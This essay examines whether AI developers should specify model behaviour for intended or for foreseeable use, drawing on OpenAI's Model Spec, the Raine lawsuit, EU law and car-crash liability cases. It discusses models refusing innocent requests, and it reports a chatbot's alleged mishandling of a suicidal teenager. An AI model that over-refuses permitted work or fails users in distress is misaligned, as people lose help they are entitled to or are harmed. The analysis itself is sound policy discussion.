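# Should AI developers specify acceptable model behaviour for intended use or for foreseeable use?

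## What an alignment target covers, and what intended and foreseeable use mean

AI developers decide how their models should behave, train them to behave that way and test whether they do. A developer's statement of the behaviour it wants is the model's *alignment target*. A developer can write the target for intended uses, which are those it designs the model for or advertises. It can also write the target for all the uses it can foresee, which include misuse and harmless uses nobody planned as well as the intended ones.

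The difference between intended and foreseeable use matters because people in distress will talk to a chatbot even if its maker sells it for homework and office work. Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using OpenAI's ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it, TechSpot reported. He died by suicide at 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI answered in November that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, reported that the company also blamed misuse. Its filing listed "unintended use" and "unforeseeable use"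 among the causes. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had been "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

A use can be unintended but still foreseeable. A company that sells a homework helper may truthfully say that it never meant the product for a suicidal teenager, but it would be making a much stronger claim if it said it could not have expected one to use it.

### The terms

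OpenAI publishes its alignment target as the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes it as a target that the company can train toward and evaluate against, and says that current models do not yet fully meet it. A published target of this kind is a *behaviour specification*. The *Model Spec* (2025) opens with goals and trade-offs, then gives the model direct instructions, including an order of priority for instructions that conflict. OpenAI revises the document often. In October 2026 it reorganised the guidance around five values, including harm minimization and human agency, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

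"Alignment" has several meanings, and *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) traces much of the confusion to disagreement about which object should be aligned and which properties it must have. An alignment target applies to the model. The product around the model also includes memory, monitoring and enforcement of the company's rules, which OpenAI keeps outside the Spec.

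The scope of the target also determines what can count as a failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a model misaligned when it acquires goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. On this definition, it is hard to call a model misaligned for giving a terrible answer to a user in distress if its developers formed no intention about such users. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that almost any harm can be described as "unintended" in retrospect, so a model can be tested only against a target set before the outcome. Developers therefore have to choose the scope in advance rather than widen it after a harm occurs.

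Four terms describe the uses a target may cover. An *intended use* is one that the developer designs, describes or promotes the model for. A *foreseeable use* is any use that a reasonable developer would expect to occur, which normally includes every intended use. Foreseeable uses that are not intended fall into two groups. *Foreseeable misuse* may be malicious, careless or merely forbidden by the provider's usage policy, the contractual rules on what users may do. An *unplanned legitimate use* is harmless or valuable, though the developer did not design for it. Six everyday uses of the homework and office chatbot, all foreseeable, are classified below.

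| Use | Class |
|---|---|
| A pupil asks for a hint on an algebra problem | Intended use |
| A shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for | Unplanned legitimate use |
| A grieving person wants to talk late at night | Unplanned legitimate use |
| A recruiter ranks applicants' CVs, which the usage policy forbids | Foreseeable misuse (forbidden) |
| A parent takes a medicine dose from an answer without checking the label | Foreseeable misuse (careless) |
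| A thief asks which shoplifting methods staff seldom notice | Foreseeable misuse (malicious) |

The recruiter comes from a hypothetical in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, in which Microsoft forbids using its assistant Copilot to filter job applications and an employee somewhere does it anyway. The request doesn't look sinister, and it is misuse only because the provider's rules forbid it.

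Real conversations can move from one row to another. The grieving person may first want comfort and an hour later ask about ways to die. Ryan McBain, a policy researcher at RAND who led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that it is ambiguous whether chatbots provide "treatment or advice or companionship", and that conversations that start benignly can go in various directions. It therefore makes more sense to sort requests in their context than to sort users.

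A use can also move from one row to another over time. A provider can turn an unplanned use into an intended one by starting to sell it, as OpenAI did in November 2026 when it offered developers configurations of its models for healthcare. What a developer could foresee also depends on what people knew when it wrote the target. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction.

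### The definitions in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, has a similar pair of terms, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. Article 3(12) defines *intended purpose* as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for it is the provider's instructions for use, promotional and sales materials and statements, and technical documentation, so an intention that appears in none of these does not count.

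Article 3(13) defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that does not accord with the intended purpose but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", which may themselves be AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) repeat that such misuse lies outside the intended purpose. A provider cannot reduce the total of foreseeable uses by describing its purpose more narrowly, because any use it excludes becomes foreseeable misuse if people will predictably do it.

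White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises Article 3(13) for leaving open whether the provider's, the deployer's or a third party's intention matters. (A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes.) Article 3(12) names the provider, so the two provisions read together are clearer than the handbook suggests. A more important gap for alignment targets is that Article 3(13) has no condition of harm or fault. On its wording, the shopkeeper and the thief who ask about shoplifting both commit "misuse". The Act has no separate term for an unplanned legitimate use, so a developer that took the word "misuse" literally could treat many harmless requests as something to prevent.

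### The choice stated formally

A little notation makes the choice exact. Let *x* be a conversation, including whatever the model can observe of its context, and let π be a behaviour, that is, a rule that gives a reply π(x) to each conversation. Let V(x, π(x)) be the value of that reply, counting benefits to the user and harms to anyone. D_I is the distribution of conversations within the intended uses, and D_F is a wider distribution that gives some probability to every foreseeable kind of conversation. The developer can then aim at one of the following:

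- **Intended use:** choose π to maximise the expected value of V(x, π(x)) when x comes from D_I.
- **Foreseeable use, by average:** choose π to maximise the same quantity when x comes from D_F.
- **Foreseeable use, by limits:** choose π to maximise expected value over D_I, subject to R_k(π) ≤ t_k for every foreseeable class of use k.

R_k is the risk that the behaviour creates in class k, and t_k is the most risk the developer will accept there. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and that definition works for R_k. Expected harm per conversation is a simple way to combine the two.

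Under the first objective, a conversation to which D_I gives zero probability contributes nothing to the score, however kind or dangerous the reply. This is what it means for a target not to *cover* a use. The trained model will still reply to such a conversation, but its reply will be a by-product of training for other purposes.

Whether a target covers a situation is a separate question from how much *weight* it gives that situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer compares two behaviours. The first finishes tasks quickly and earns 10 points in an ordinary conversation, but it misses signs of crisis and loses 200 points on average with a user in distress. The second watches for those signs and occasionally interrupts ordinary work as a result, so it earns 9.5 points in an ordinary conversation and 5 with a user in distress.

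Over intended uses alone, the brisk behaviour scores higher, 10 to 9.5. If the developer averages over D_F and one conversation in a hundred involves distress, the attentive behaviour scores higher, 9.46 to 7.9. If the share is one in a thousand, the brisk behaviour scores higher again, 9.79 to 9.50, although the target now covers users in distress. The two behaviours score equally when the share is about one in 411. Averaging over foreseeable use can therefore serve a rare group as badly as excluding it would. A separate limit on expected harm in each class can prevent this, because any ceiling below 200 points in the distress class rules out the brisk behaviour, however rare the class is.

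Ordinary tasks would dominate any alignment target that weighted uses by how often they occur. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* found that three-quarters of consumer conversations concern practical guidance, information and writing. A developer can give a rare use more weight by oversampling it in training, scoring its harms more severely or setting a separate limit for it.

The weight given to each kind of conversation matters because the model often cannot tell them apart. OpenAI notes that the model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. The shopkeeper and the thief can type the same sentence, so one reply has to serve both. If the model could tell every kind of conversation apart, the weights would hardly matter, because it could give each kind its best reply without making its replies to the others worse.

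The limits could apply to the risk per conversation or to the total risk across all conversations. Großmann observes that even rare failures can add up to substantial risk at large scale. If a model mishandles one conversation in 100,000, a class of use with a million conversations a week produces ten bad replies a week. A limit on the total would allow less risk per conversation as use grew, while a limit per conversation would stay the same.

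### Covering a use does not mean refusing it

An alignment target covers a use if it specifies what the model should do when that use occurs. It can specify refusal, but that is often a poor choice. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in 2024, gives the example of a small retailer who asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some methods rather than refusing. Another example in the announcement involves an intended use, in which the model acts as a mathematics tutor and is instructed to give a pupil hints but not the full solution. In both cases the target specifies how the model should help.

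The rules about distress are mixed in the same way. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules of the February 2025 version, including "Do not encourage self-harm" and "Support users in mental health discussions". A model that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide would obey the first rule but break the second.

OpenAI builds this into the structure of the Spec. Hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override, are mostly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Defaults are best guesses at good behaviour when nobody has asked for anything else, and people can change them. A developer can cover a foreseeable use with a prohibition, a default or both, so a wide target need not be restrictive. Whether wide targets make models refuse more in practice is an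 empirical question.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about intended and foreseeable use often mix up what the model should do, what the developer tests and who is responsible for harm. A developer can set one scope for its alignment target and another for its tests, and a court may apply a third.

OpenAI's handling of distress shows the difference between the first two. In October 2025 the company revised the Spec to make what it called longstanding goals more explicit, including that the model should support users' real-world relationships. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also announced that the standard safety tests for future models, which had long measured suicide and self-harm, would add emotional reliance on AI and non-suicidal mental health emergencies. By its own account, then, OpenAI held some goals before it routinely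 tested for them. Tests are also sparser than targets. OpenAI's evaluation suite for the Spec is designed to cover as many of its assertions as possible with a small number of examples. Testers can also probe a use that the target omits, but they will then have no agreed standard for calling the result a fault.

Responsibility for harm does not follow automatically from either. Großmann argues that a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment, because an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges conduct by what was knowable at the time. A model might follow its target exactly and still hurt someone because the target was careless. The complaint would then be against the developer's choice of target, and showing that the model had met that target would be no defence.

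An alignment target and a lawsuit also differ in what must be foreseeable, because a target concerns kinds of use and a lawsuit usually concerns one person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that when a woman sued over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that it could not have known what the gunman planned. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle whether a reasonable developer would expect some users to discuss planned violence with a chatbot. In the Raine case, the word "unforeseeable" is hard to defend, at least as a description of the kind of use, because a company with longstanding tests for conversations about suicide expected such conversations.

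Developers have to write their alignment targets before the courts have settled the question of responsibility. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a court has coordinated some of the mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought new complaints against the company in one week of October 2026.

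## The case for specifying over intended use

Most people who defend writing an alignment target only for intended uses accept that somebody should deal with misuse, but they doubt that a statement of the model's desired behaviour is the place to do it. Some of them were writing about a related problem, such as risk assessment or the labelling of medical devices, so their reasoning applies to alignment targets only by extension.

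### Safety within a stated domain

Engineers who build driverless cars first write down the car's *operational design domain*, the conditions they designed it to drive in, such as the type of road and the weather. They then collect evidence that the car is safe in those conditions, rather than everywhere. A car that drives safely on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets or in snow, and more highway driving in clear weather would not rule that out.

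In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that assessors of AI should work in the same way. Companies were releasing general models such as GPT-3 without a stated domain. Khlaaf thought this made the models' safety impossible to evaluate, because they had too many applications, and therefore too many risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. On this view, a company that wants to use a general model in several fields should assess the risks of each intended use separately, since the same fault can have different causes and consequences in a hospital and in a newsroom.

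The assessor first describes the domain, including the application, the people involved (from end users to those who label the training data) and the points where the system could fail or be attacked. The description also covers characteristics such as age and disability, because harms often fall unevenly. The assessor then lists the domain's hazards and rates each by severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's illustrations, a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. The severity is "critical" and the likelihood is "occasional", meaning between one in 1,000 and one in ten. Khlaaf admits that estimating such likelihoods for AI is an open problem, but it would be even harder for an assessor who did not know who was using the model and for what.

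*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, includes the same condition in its central claim, that the system should achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk "while operating within its defined scope". The advantage for an alignment target is that the developer can test what it has promised. It can sample conversations from a stated set of uses and count the failures, whereas a sample of everything people might do with a model will always leave something out.

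Khlaaf also provides the best reason not to stop at intended use. In safety engineering, a system is safe if it does not harm people or their surroundings, and a system can do harm by working exactly as its designers wanted. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for "equating safety measures with a system meeting its intent", and argues that this has let them "abdicate safety". Driverless cars illustrate the difference. The requirement that a car move into the correct lane before a turn describes what its owner wants. Other road users are protected by a separate requirement that the car not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force someone travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve too sharply.

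A stated domain therefore marks where the evidence of safety holds, but harm matters outside it too. Carmakers already act on this. Under the industry's standard classification, a highly automated car that reaches the limit of its domain must be able to bring itself to a safe state without human help, usually by stopping, so its designers have to specify what it does there. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be to decline every request outside its domain, but that would be a poor reply to a user in crisis.

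### Behaviour suited to a role

Giving someone the answer to an algebra problem is usually bad work for a tutor but good work for an office assistant. If the right reply depends on the job, a developer must know the job before specifying the reply. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give this idea a theoretical basis in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the common assumption that aligning an AI system means making it satisfy somebody's preferences.

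Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a person's preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, so it is unclear what satisfying them would mean. They also argue that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A system built only to satisfy its user's preferences would help a thief as readily as a shopkeeper. Developers can learn a numerical reward from people's choices for a narrow task, where people are willing to trade everything off on one scale, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this fails for an assistant with a broad remit.

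One proposal is to align each AI system with the standards appropriate to its social role. A narrow system would have to meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant would have to meet the ideal of a good assistant. The proposal's supporters expect many AI systems with different standards, rather than one system that serves the combined preferences of humanity.

OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) includes an example of how a model's behaviour should depend on its role. A business has set up the model as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. The model should reply that its expertise is in cooking and offer help with that. A general chatbot should answer the same question.

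However, roles carry duties outside the job description. A mathematics tutor who heard a pupil talk about suicide and carried on with the lesson would be a bad tutor, even though tutors aren't hired to handle such situations. People judge someone in a role partly by how they handle events that anyone in that role can expect, so the standards of a role extend to foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. OpenAI's rules for the recipe app partly follow this reasoning. The business can restrict the topics, but it cannot override the rule against encouraging self-harm, which requires the model to always advise a user in imminent danger to seek immediate help. The business can switch off the fuller default guidance on supporting users through mental health discussions.

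The role of a general assistant also excludes very little. A good human assistant helps with whatever comes up, so that ideal is a better guide to how to help than to which uses to leave out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards, so the developer could not settle the matter alone. Shop owners, for example, have a stake in what a chatbot tells thieves, and they would have little reason to accept a standard that covered only the uses the developer intended.

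### Context the model cannot see

A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that they must open an attachment. Nothing in the text is malicious. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never sees. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue from such cases that a model usually lacks the information it would need to recognise misuse. To refuse all phishing emails, it would have to refuse to write emails at all.

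Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other cases. A model has no information about whether a question comes from a pupil's homework. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly ask about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model could be sure of not helping only by refusing all bioengineering requests. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help a disinformation campaign by summarising real news stories, which the campaigners would then put in a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

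Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also review an account after hundreds of requests, so its analysts have far more evidence than the model has when it answers one. If developers rely on the model instead, Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to miss real misuse and refuse innocent requests.

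They make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which they think models should refuse to produce because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also consider their argument weaker for accidents than for misuse, and it does not cover people's reliance on bad medical or legal advice. It therefore gives a developer no reason to ignore a parent who takes a medicine dose from a chatbot's answer without checking the label. If the dose is wrong, the error is in the answer, where the developer can look for it.

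OpenAI divided responsibility in a similar way when it announced its first Model Spec in May 2024. The announcement paired the shopkeeper's question with a request for tips on getting away with shoplifting, which the model should refuse. A thief could still learn something from the answer to the shopkeeper, but OpenAI called that "an issue of human misuse rather than AI misbehavior". It would deal with such a person under its usage policies, possibly by taking action against the account. The full Model Spec explained that it would be "impractical to avoid providing any knowledge" with a possible negative use (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2024).

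The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 still contained the passage, almost unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning it, but both revisions included small edits that the notes do not itemise, so the notes do not show whether the current text keeps the passage. The 2025 version applied the same division to spam and scams. OpenAI said that these are hard to address through the model's behaviour, because they depend on how people use the content afterwards, and that it deals with them mainly through the system around the model.

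*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts some of their points but rejects their general rule. It argues that the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the system or setting around it, and that finding that place takes judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's correction to their own essay supports this reply. They had listed intimate images made without consent as an exception to their argument. A reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented, so it can refuse those images only by refusing all intimate images. They agreed, but still considered refusing to generate any nudes a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

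A simple inequality explains the difference. Suppose that harmful and harmless users send identical requests. Let *p* be the share of harmful ones, *h* the extra harm that the model's help makes possible, and *b* the benefit to a harmless user. Leaving other costs aside, the model does better to refuse than to help when

p × h > (1 − p) × b.

If one email request in 10,000 comes from a fraudster, refusing them all is justified only if the extra harm from helping the fraudster is more than 9,999 times the benefit of helping an ordinary user. If one request in ten for intimate images lacks the subject's consent, the threshold falls to nine times. (Both shares are invented.) The extra harm is smaller when the user could easily have done the same thing without the model, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want assessors to measure a model's marginal risk.

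One reply has to serve everyone who sends the same request, so the best reply depends partly on the people who would misuse it. A developer that tells its model to write emails has judged that the benefit outweighs the harm from phishing. OpenAI seems to have made a similar judgement about shoplifting. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, the model should list common methods for a shopkeeper "without detailed instructions for how to carry them out". That limit is hard to explain unless OpenAI expected thieves to read the list too.

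Models can also have more context when they do more of the work. A model that only drafts an email has no information about the page the email links to, but an AI agent that builds a fake login page and then sends the email has access to both. Attackers can still split the job between separate sessions, so the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor describe does not disappear.

### Foreseeing a harm without intending it

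A developer may know that some people will misuse its model and still object that it never wanted them to. Moral philosophers have long treated the difference between foreseeing harm and intending it as important. In the thirteenth century Thomas Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, because the defender intends only to save their own life. Later writers developed this idea into the *doctrine of double effect*, which sets out when someone may do something they know will have both good and bad effects.

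The usual version of the doctrine of double effect permits an act with both good and bad effects if it meets four conditions: the act is not wrong in itself, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the bad. On this view, a doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain while foreseeing that it might shorten the patient's life, but may not give it in order to kill.

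Answering the shopkeeper easily meets the first three conditions. Telling people about shoplifting methods is not wrong in itself, OpenAI wants to help shops rather than thieves, and the shopkeeper benefits whether or not any thief learns anything. A developer could therefore argue that its alignment target should describe the good it is trying to do and treat foreseen misuse as a side effect for which other people are mainly to blame.

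OpenAI's rules about stated intent also fit this way of thinking. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a model should tell a user the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius, about 4.2 cubic metres, but refuse if the user says they want the figure in order to buy enough explosives. The refusal prevents almost nothing, because anyone can look up the formula for the volume of a sphere. OpenAI's reason is that helping someone who has stated an illicit intent would be "an implicit endorsement" of it. Catholic moral theologians draw a similar line between sharing a wrongdoer's purpose, which they forbid, and merely making the wrongdoing easier, which they sometimes allow.

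Double effect cannot justify a target limited to intended uses, because its fourth condition is proportion. To judge whether the good outweighs the bad, a developer has to estimate the bad, which means considering how many thieves will ask and what they will do with the answer. The doctrine can excuse a developer for allowing some foreseen misuse, but not for leaving that misuse out of the calculation.

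The condition may also require more than that the good outweigh the harm. Aquinas held that a defender who uses more force than necessary acts wrongly, even in a good cause. The political philosopher Michael Walzer, writing about civilian deaths in war, argued that soldiers must actively try to reduce the harm they foresee, even if they must make some sacrifice to do so. Suppose a short list of shoplifting methods saves shops $50,000 and enables $2,000 of extra theft, while a more detailed answer saves $51,000 and enables $20,000. Both answers do more good than harm, but the added detail saves only $1,000 more and enables $18,000 more theft, so a developer that followed Walzer would have its model give the short list.

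### Off-label use of medical devices

American medical device law applies the distinction between knowing about a use and intending it. Doctors may use an approved device for a purpose that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, which is called *off-label use*. Manufacturers often know about it. If their knowledge alone made the new purpose an intended use, a manufacturer could be selling an unapproved product because of doctors' decisions.

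The federal regulation on the meaning of intended uses, 21 CFR 801.4, defines intended use by the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a device's labelling. Regulators can infer that intent from what the company says, the design of the device or the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Since a 2021 revision, a firm is not considered to intend an unapproved use of an approved or cleared device solely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. An older version required a manufacturer that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it.

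An AI developer could use the principle to argue that the alignment target for its homework assistant need not cover emotional support. The developer knows that people use the assistant this way, but did not build or advertise it for that purpose.

The comparison fails in an important respect because the 2021 provision concerns use by health care providers, who are trained and licensed and who take responsibility for choosing the treatment. No such professional stands between a chatbot and a lonely teenager. Device law also does not let the FDA ignore foreseen off-label use. When the agency clears a new device because it is similar to one already on the market, and finds a reasonable likelihood that people will use it for an unlisted purpose that could cause harm, it can require a warning about that purpose in the labelling, even if the manufacturer does not intend the use.

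### Who states the intention

All these arguments depend on the intended use, which the developer usually defines. Developers have an incentive to define it narrowly, because safety is easier to prove within a smaller scope. A carmaker could truthfully promise that its car is safe if the promise covered only empty car parks. Similarly, a chatbot company could declare that it intends its product only for lawful purposes and for adults in good mental health. Nearly every serious harm would then fall outside the intended use, but the model would be no safer.

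Philosophers have found the same weakness in the doctrine of double effect. Jonathan Bennett considered a bomber who attacks civilians to break an enemy's morale. The bomber could say that he needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends, so their actual deaths are an unintended side effect. Almost nobody accepts this excuse, but philosophers have struggled to state a rule that excludes it and still permits the cases the doctrine should permit.

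Courts can remedy this more practically by looking for evidence of intention beyond the company's own description. At a 2016 trial in Boston, federal prosecutors argued that Acclarent, a maker of sinus devices, had really meant one product to deliver a steroid, although the FDA had cleared it for use with saline. The jury acquitted two former executives of the more serious fraud charges but, despite the clearance, convicted them of misdemeanours for distributing the device.

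Under the same approach, a general-purpose chatbot would have a very broad intended use, although parts of the software industry argue that such a product has no particular intended use. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to become "a foundational technology for society", comparable to basic internet infrastructure. A company that designs and promotes its model on that basis would struggle to claim that it intended the model only for homework and office work.

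## The case for specifying over foreseeable use

American carmakers once argued that they had no duty to protect people in crashes, because nobody intends a car to crash. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 1966, but another rejected it two years later. The rejection became the general rule in *product liability* law, which decides when a maker must pay for harm that its product causes. The reasons for that rule also support an alignment target that covers foreseeable use.

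### From intended to foreseeable use in the courts

Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed on him and he died. His estate sued General Motors, arguing that the car's X-shaped frame lacked the side rails that would have given him some protection. In the Seventh Circuit's *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three judges upheld the dismissal of the claim. They accepted that General Motors could foresee collisions, but held that a car's "intended purpose" did not include them. They added that General Motors also knew that people sometimes drive into water, but nobody suggested that it had to fit its cars with pontoons. They said that any requirement to make cars safe to crash in should come from the legislature.

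The third judge, Kiley, thought a maker owed its customers reasonable protection from accidents that were "expected and foreseeable yet unavoidable by the purchaser despite careful use". More than 45,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Kiley also quoted an advertisement in which General Motors promoted the side rails of another of its cars, the 1959 Oldsmobile, for "added protection against impacts on the body sides". The company was using crash protection to sell one car while denying that it had to consider crashes when designing another.

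Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft ran unbroken from just ahead of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. General Motors replied that the intended use of a car did not include collisions. The Eighth Circuit, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), called this reading "much too narrow and unrealistic" and sent the case back to the lower court. It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time involved in an accident that injured or killed someone. A company that knew this could not excuse itself by saying that it never intended the accidents.

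The Eighth Circuit kept the idea of intended use, but held that a car is intended to travel on real roads, which are crowded and fast, so collisions are "a frequent and inevitable contingency" of normal use. The same reasoning applies easily to a homework chatbot, because some pupils will be in distress when they use it. It applies less easily to a thief, because thieves are not an inevitable part of selling homework help.

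The judges also limited the duty to reasonable care, given the technology of the time. They agreed with General Motors that it did not have to build an accident-proof car or one that floats. It would be liable only for the injuries its design added to those the collision would have caused anyway.

Other courts then had to choose between the two rules, which are compared in the Nebraska case *Friedrich v. Anderson*. Most chose foreseeable use, and *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* later called the Larsen ruling a "landmark decision". In 1977, the court that had ruled against the Evans family overruled that decision.

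A year later California's highest court considered a use that the maker called misuse. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a machine that raises loads as high as 32 feet, on a building site. He had used it only a few times and was filling in for the regular operator, who had called in sick because he thought the ground was too steep for the machine and was afraid to make the lifts. When Barker's load of timber seemed to tip, he jumped clear, and a falling piece hit him. The maker argued that nobody should have used the loader on such a slope and that Barker lacked the skill to operate it. The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether the loader was "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and they found for the maker, ten to two.

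In the Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the judges reversed that verdict. They objected to the words "intended use", among others, because the jurors might have decided that the maker did not intend an inexperienced worker to operate the loader, although it could reasonably have foreseen that one would. The court then set out two tests, and a design that fails either of them is defective:

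- **Consumer expectations:** the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner".
- **Risk and benefit:** the design caused the injury, and the maker cannot show that the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors can weigh how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for users.

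In 1997 the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and academics, adopted a new summary of product liability law, the Restatement (Third) of Torts. Section 2(b) calls a design defective when a *reasonable alternative design* could have reduced or avoided "the foreseeable risks of harm" and its omission makes the product "not reasonably safe". The injured person has to prove this, whereas in California the maker has to justify its design once the injured person has shown that the design caused the harm. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015) calls the requirement for an alternative design the most controversial feature of the Restatement's treatment of products. Henderson and Twerski, who drafted the Restatement, defend the requirement in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, arguing that most American courts already required an alternative and that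 consumers' expectations are not workable as the only test.

The requirement would also improve arguments about alignment targets. Someone who thinks a model handled a suicidal user badly should be able to describe a better way to handle such users. For example, the model could keep talking, give no information about methods and urge the user to contact someone who can help. This is more plausible than ending the conversation, which would leave people alone at the worst moment. The developer can then compare both proposals with what its model does now.

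### Safety standards and the new European directive

Engineers consider foreseeable use before anyone has been hurt. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* much as the AI Act does, but adds that the "readily predictable human behaviour" that leads to such misuse includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities.

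Guide 51 recommends that designers first identify the likely users, then the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, and then the hazards that arise in each. They then estimate the risk of each hazard and reduce it until it is tolerable. Even if a supplier feels that customers are using the product wrongly, the guide calls for a design that allows for what they are known to do. It also requires standards writers to consider uses that are unintended but readily predictable from users' collective experience, whether or not anyone would call them misuse.

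The guide also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. A safer design comes first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because guards can fail and people do not always follow instructions. For a chatbot, the closest match to design is how the developer trains the model to behave. A filter that blocks certain replies is like a guard, and a usage policy is like information for users. The match is loose, because a determined user can sometimes talk a model out of its training, which is not possible with a machine's physical design. Still, by this ranking, a developer should not leave a foreseeable harm to its usage policy if it could train the model to avoid it.

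European lawmakers have now applied similar principles to software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date. The 1985 law still governs older products.

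The directive counts software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) state that the provider of an AI system should count as a manufacturer. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the "reasonably foreseeable use of the product", but does not have to find that the manufacturer was at fault.

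It is less obvious whether foreseeable use includes misuse. The European Commission's original proposal, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse", but the final article mentions only use. In the recitals, however, the European Union explains that foreseeable use includes "misuse that is not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. It adds that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Another recital, about what claimants must prove, refers to uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". These descriptions would probably cover the parent who takes a medicine dose from a chatbot without checking the label, but probably not the thief who asks about shoplifting.

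The directive also covers fewer harms than a developer would want to consider. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for discrimination alone. If a recruiter foreseeably misused a chatbot to rank job applicants and it discriminated against some of them, those applicants would have no claim under the directive for the discrimination, although they might under other laws.

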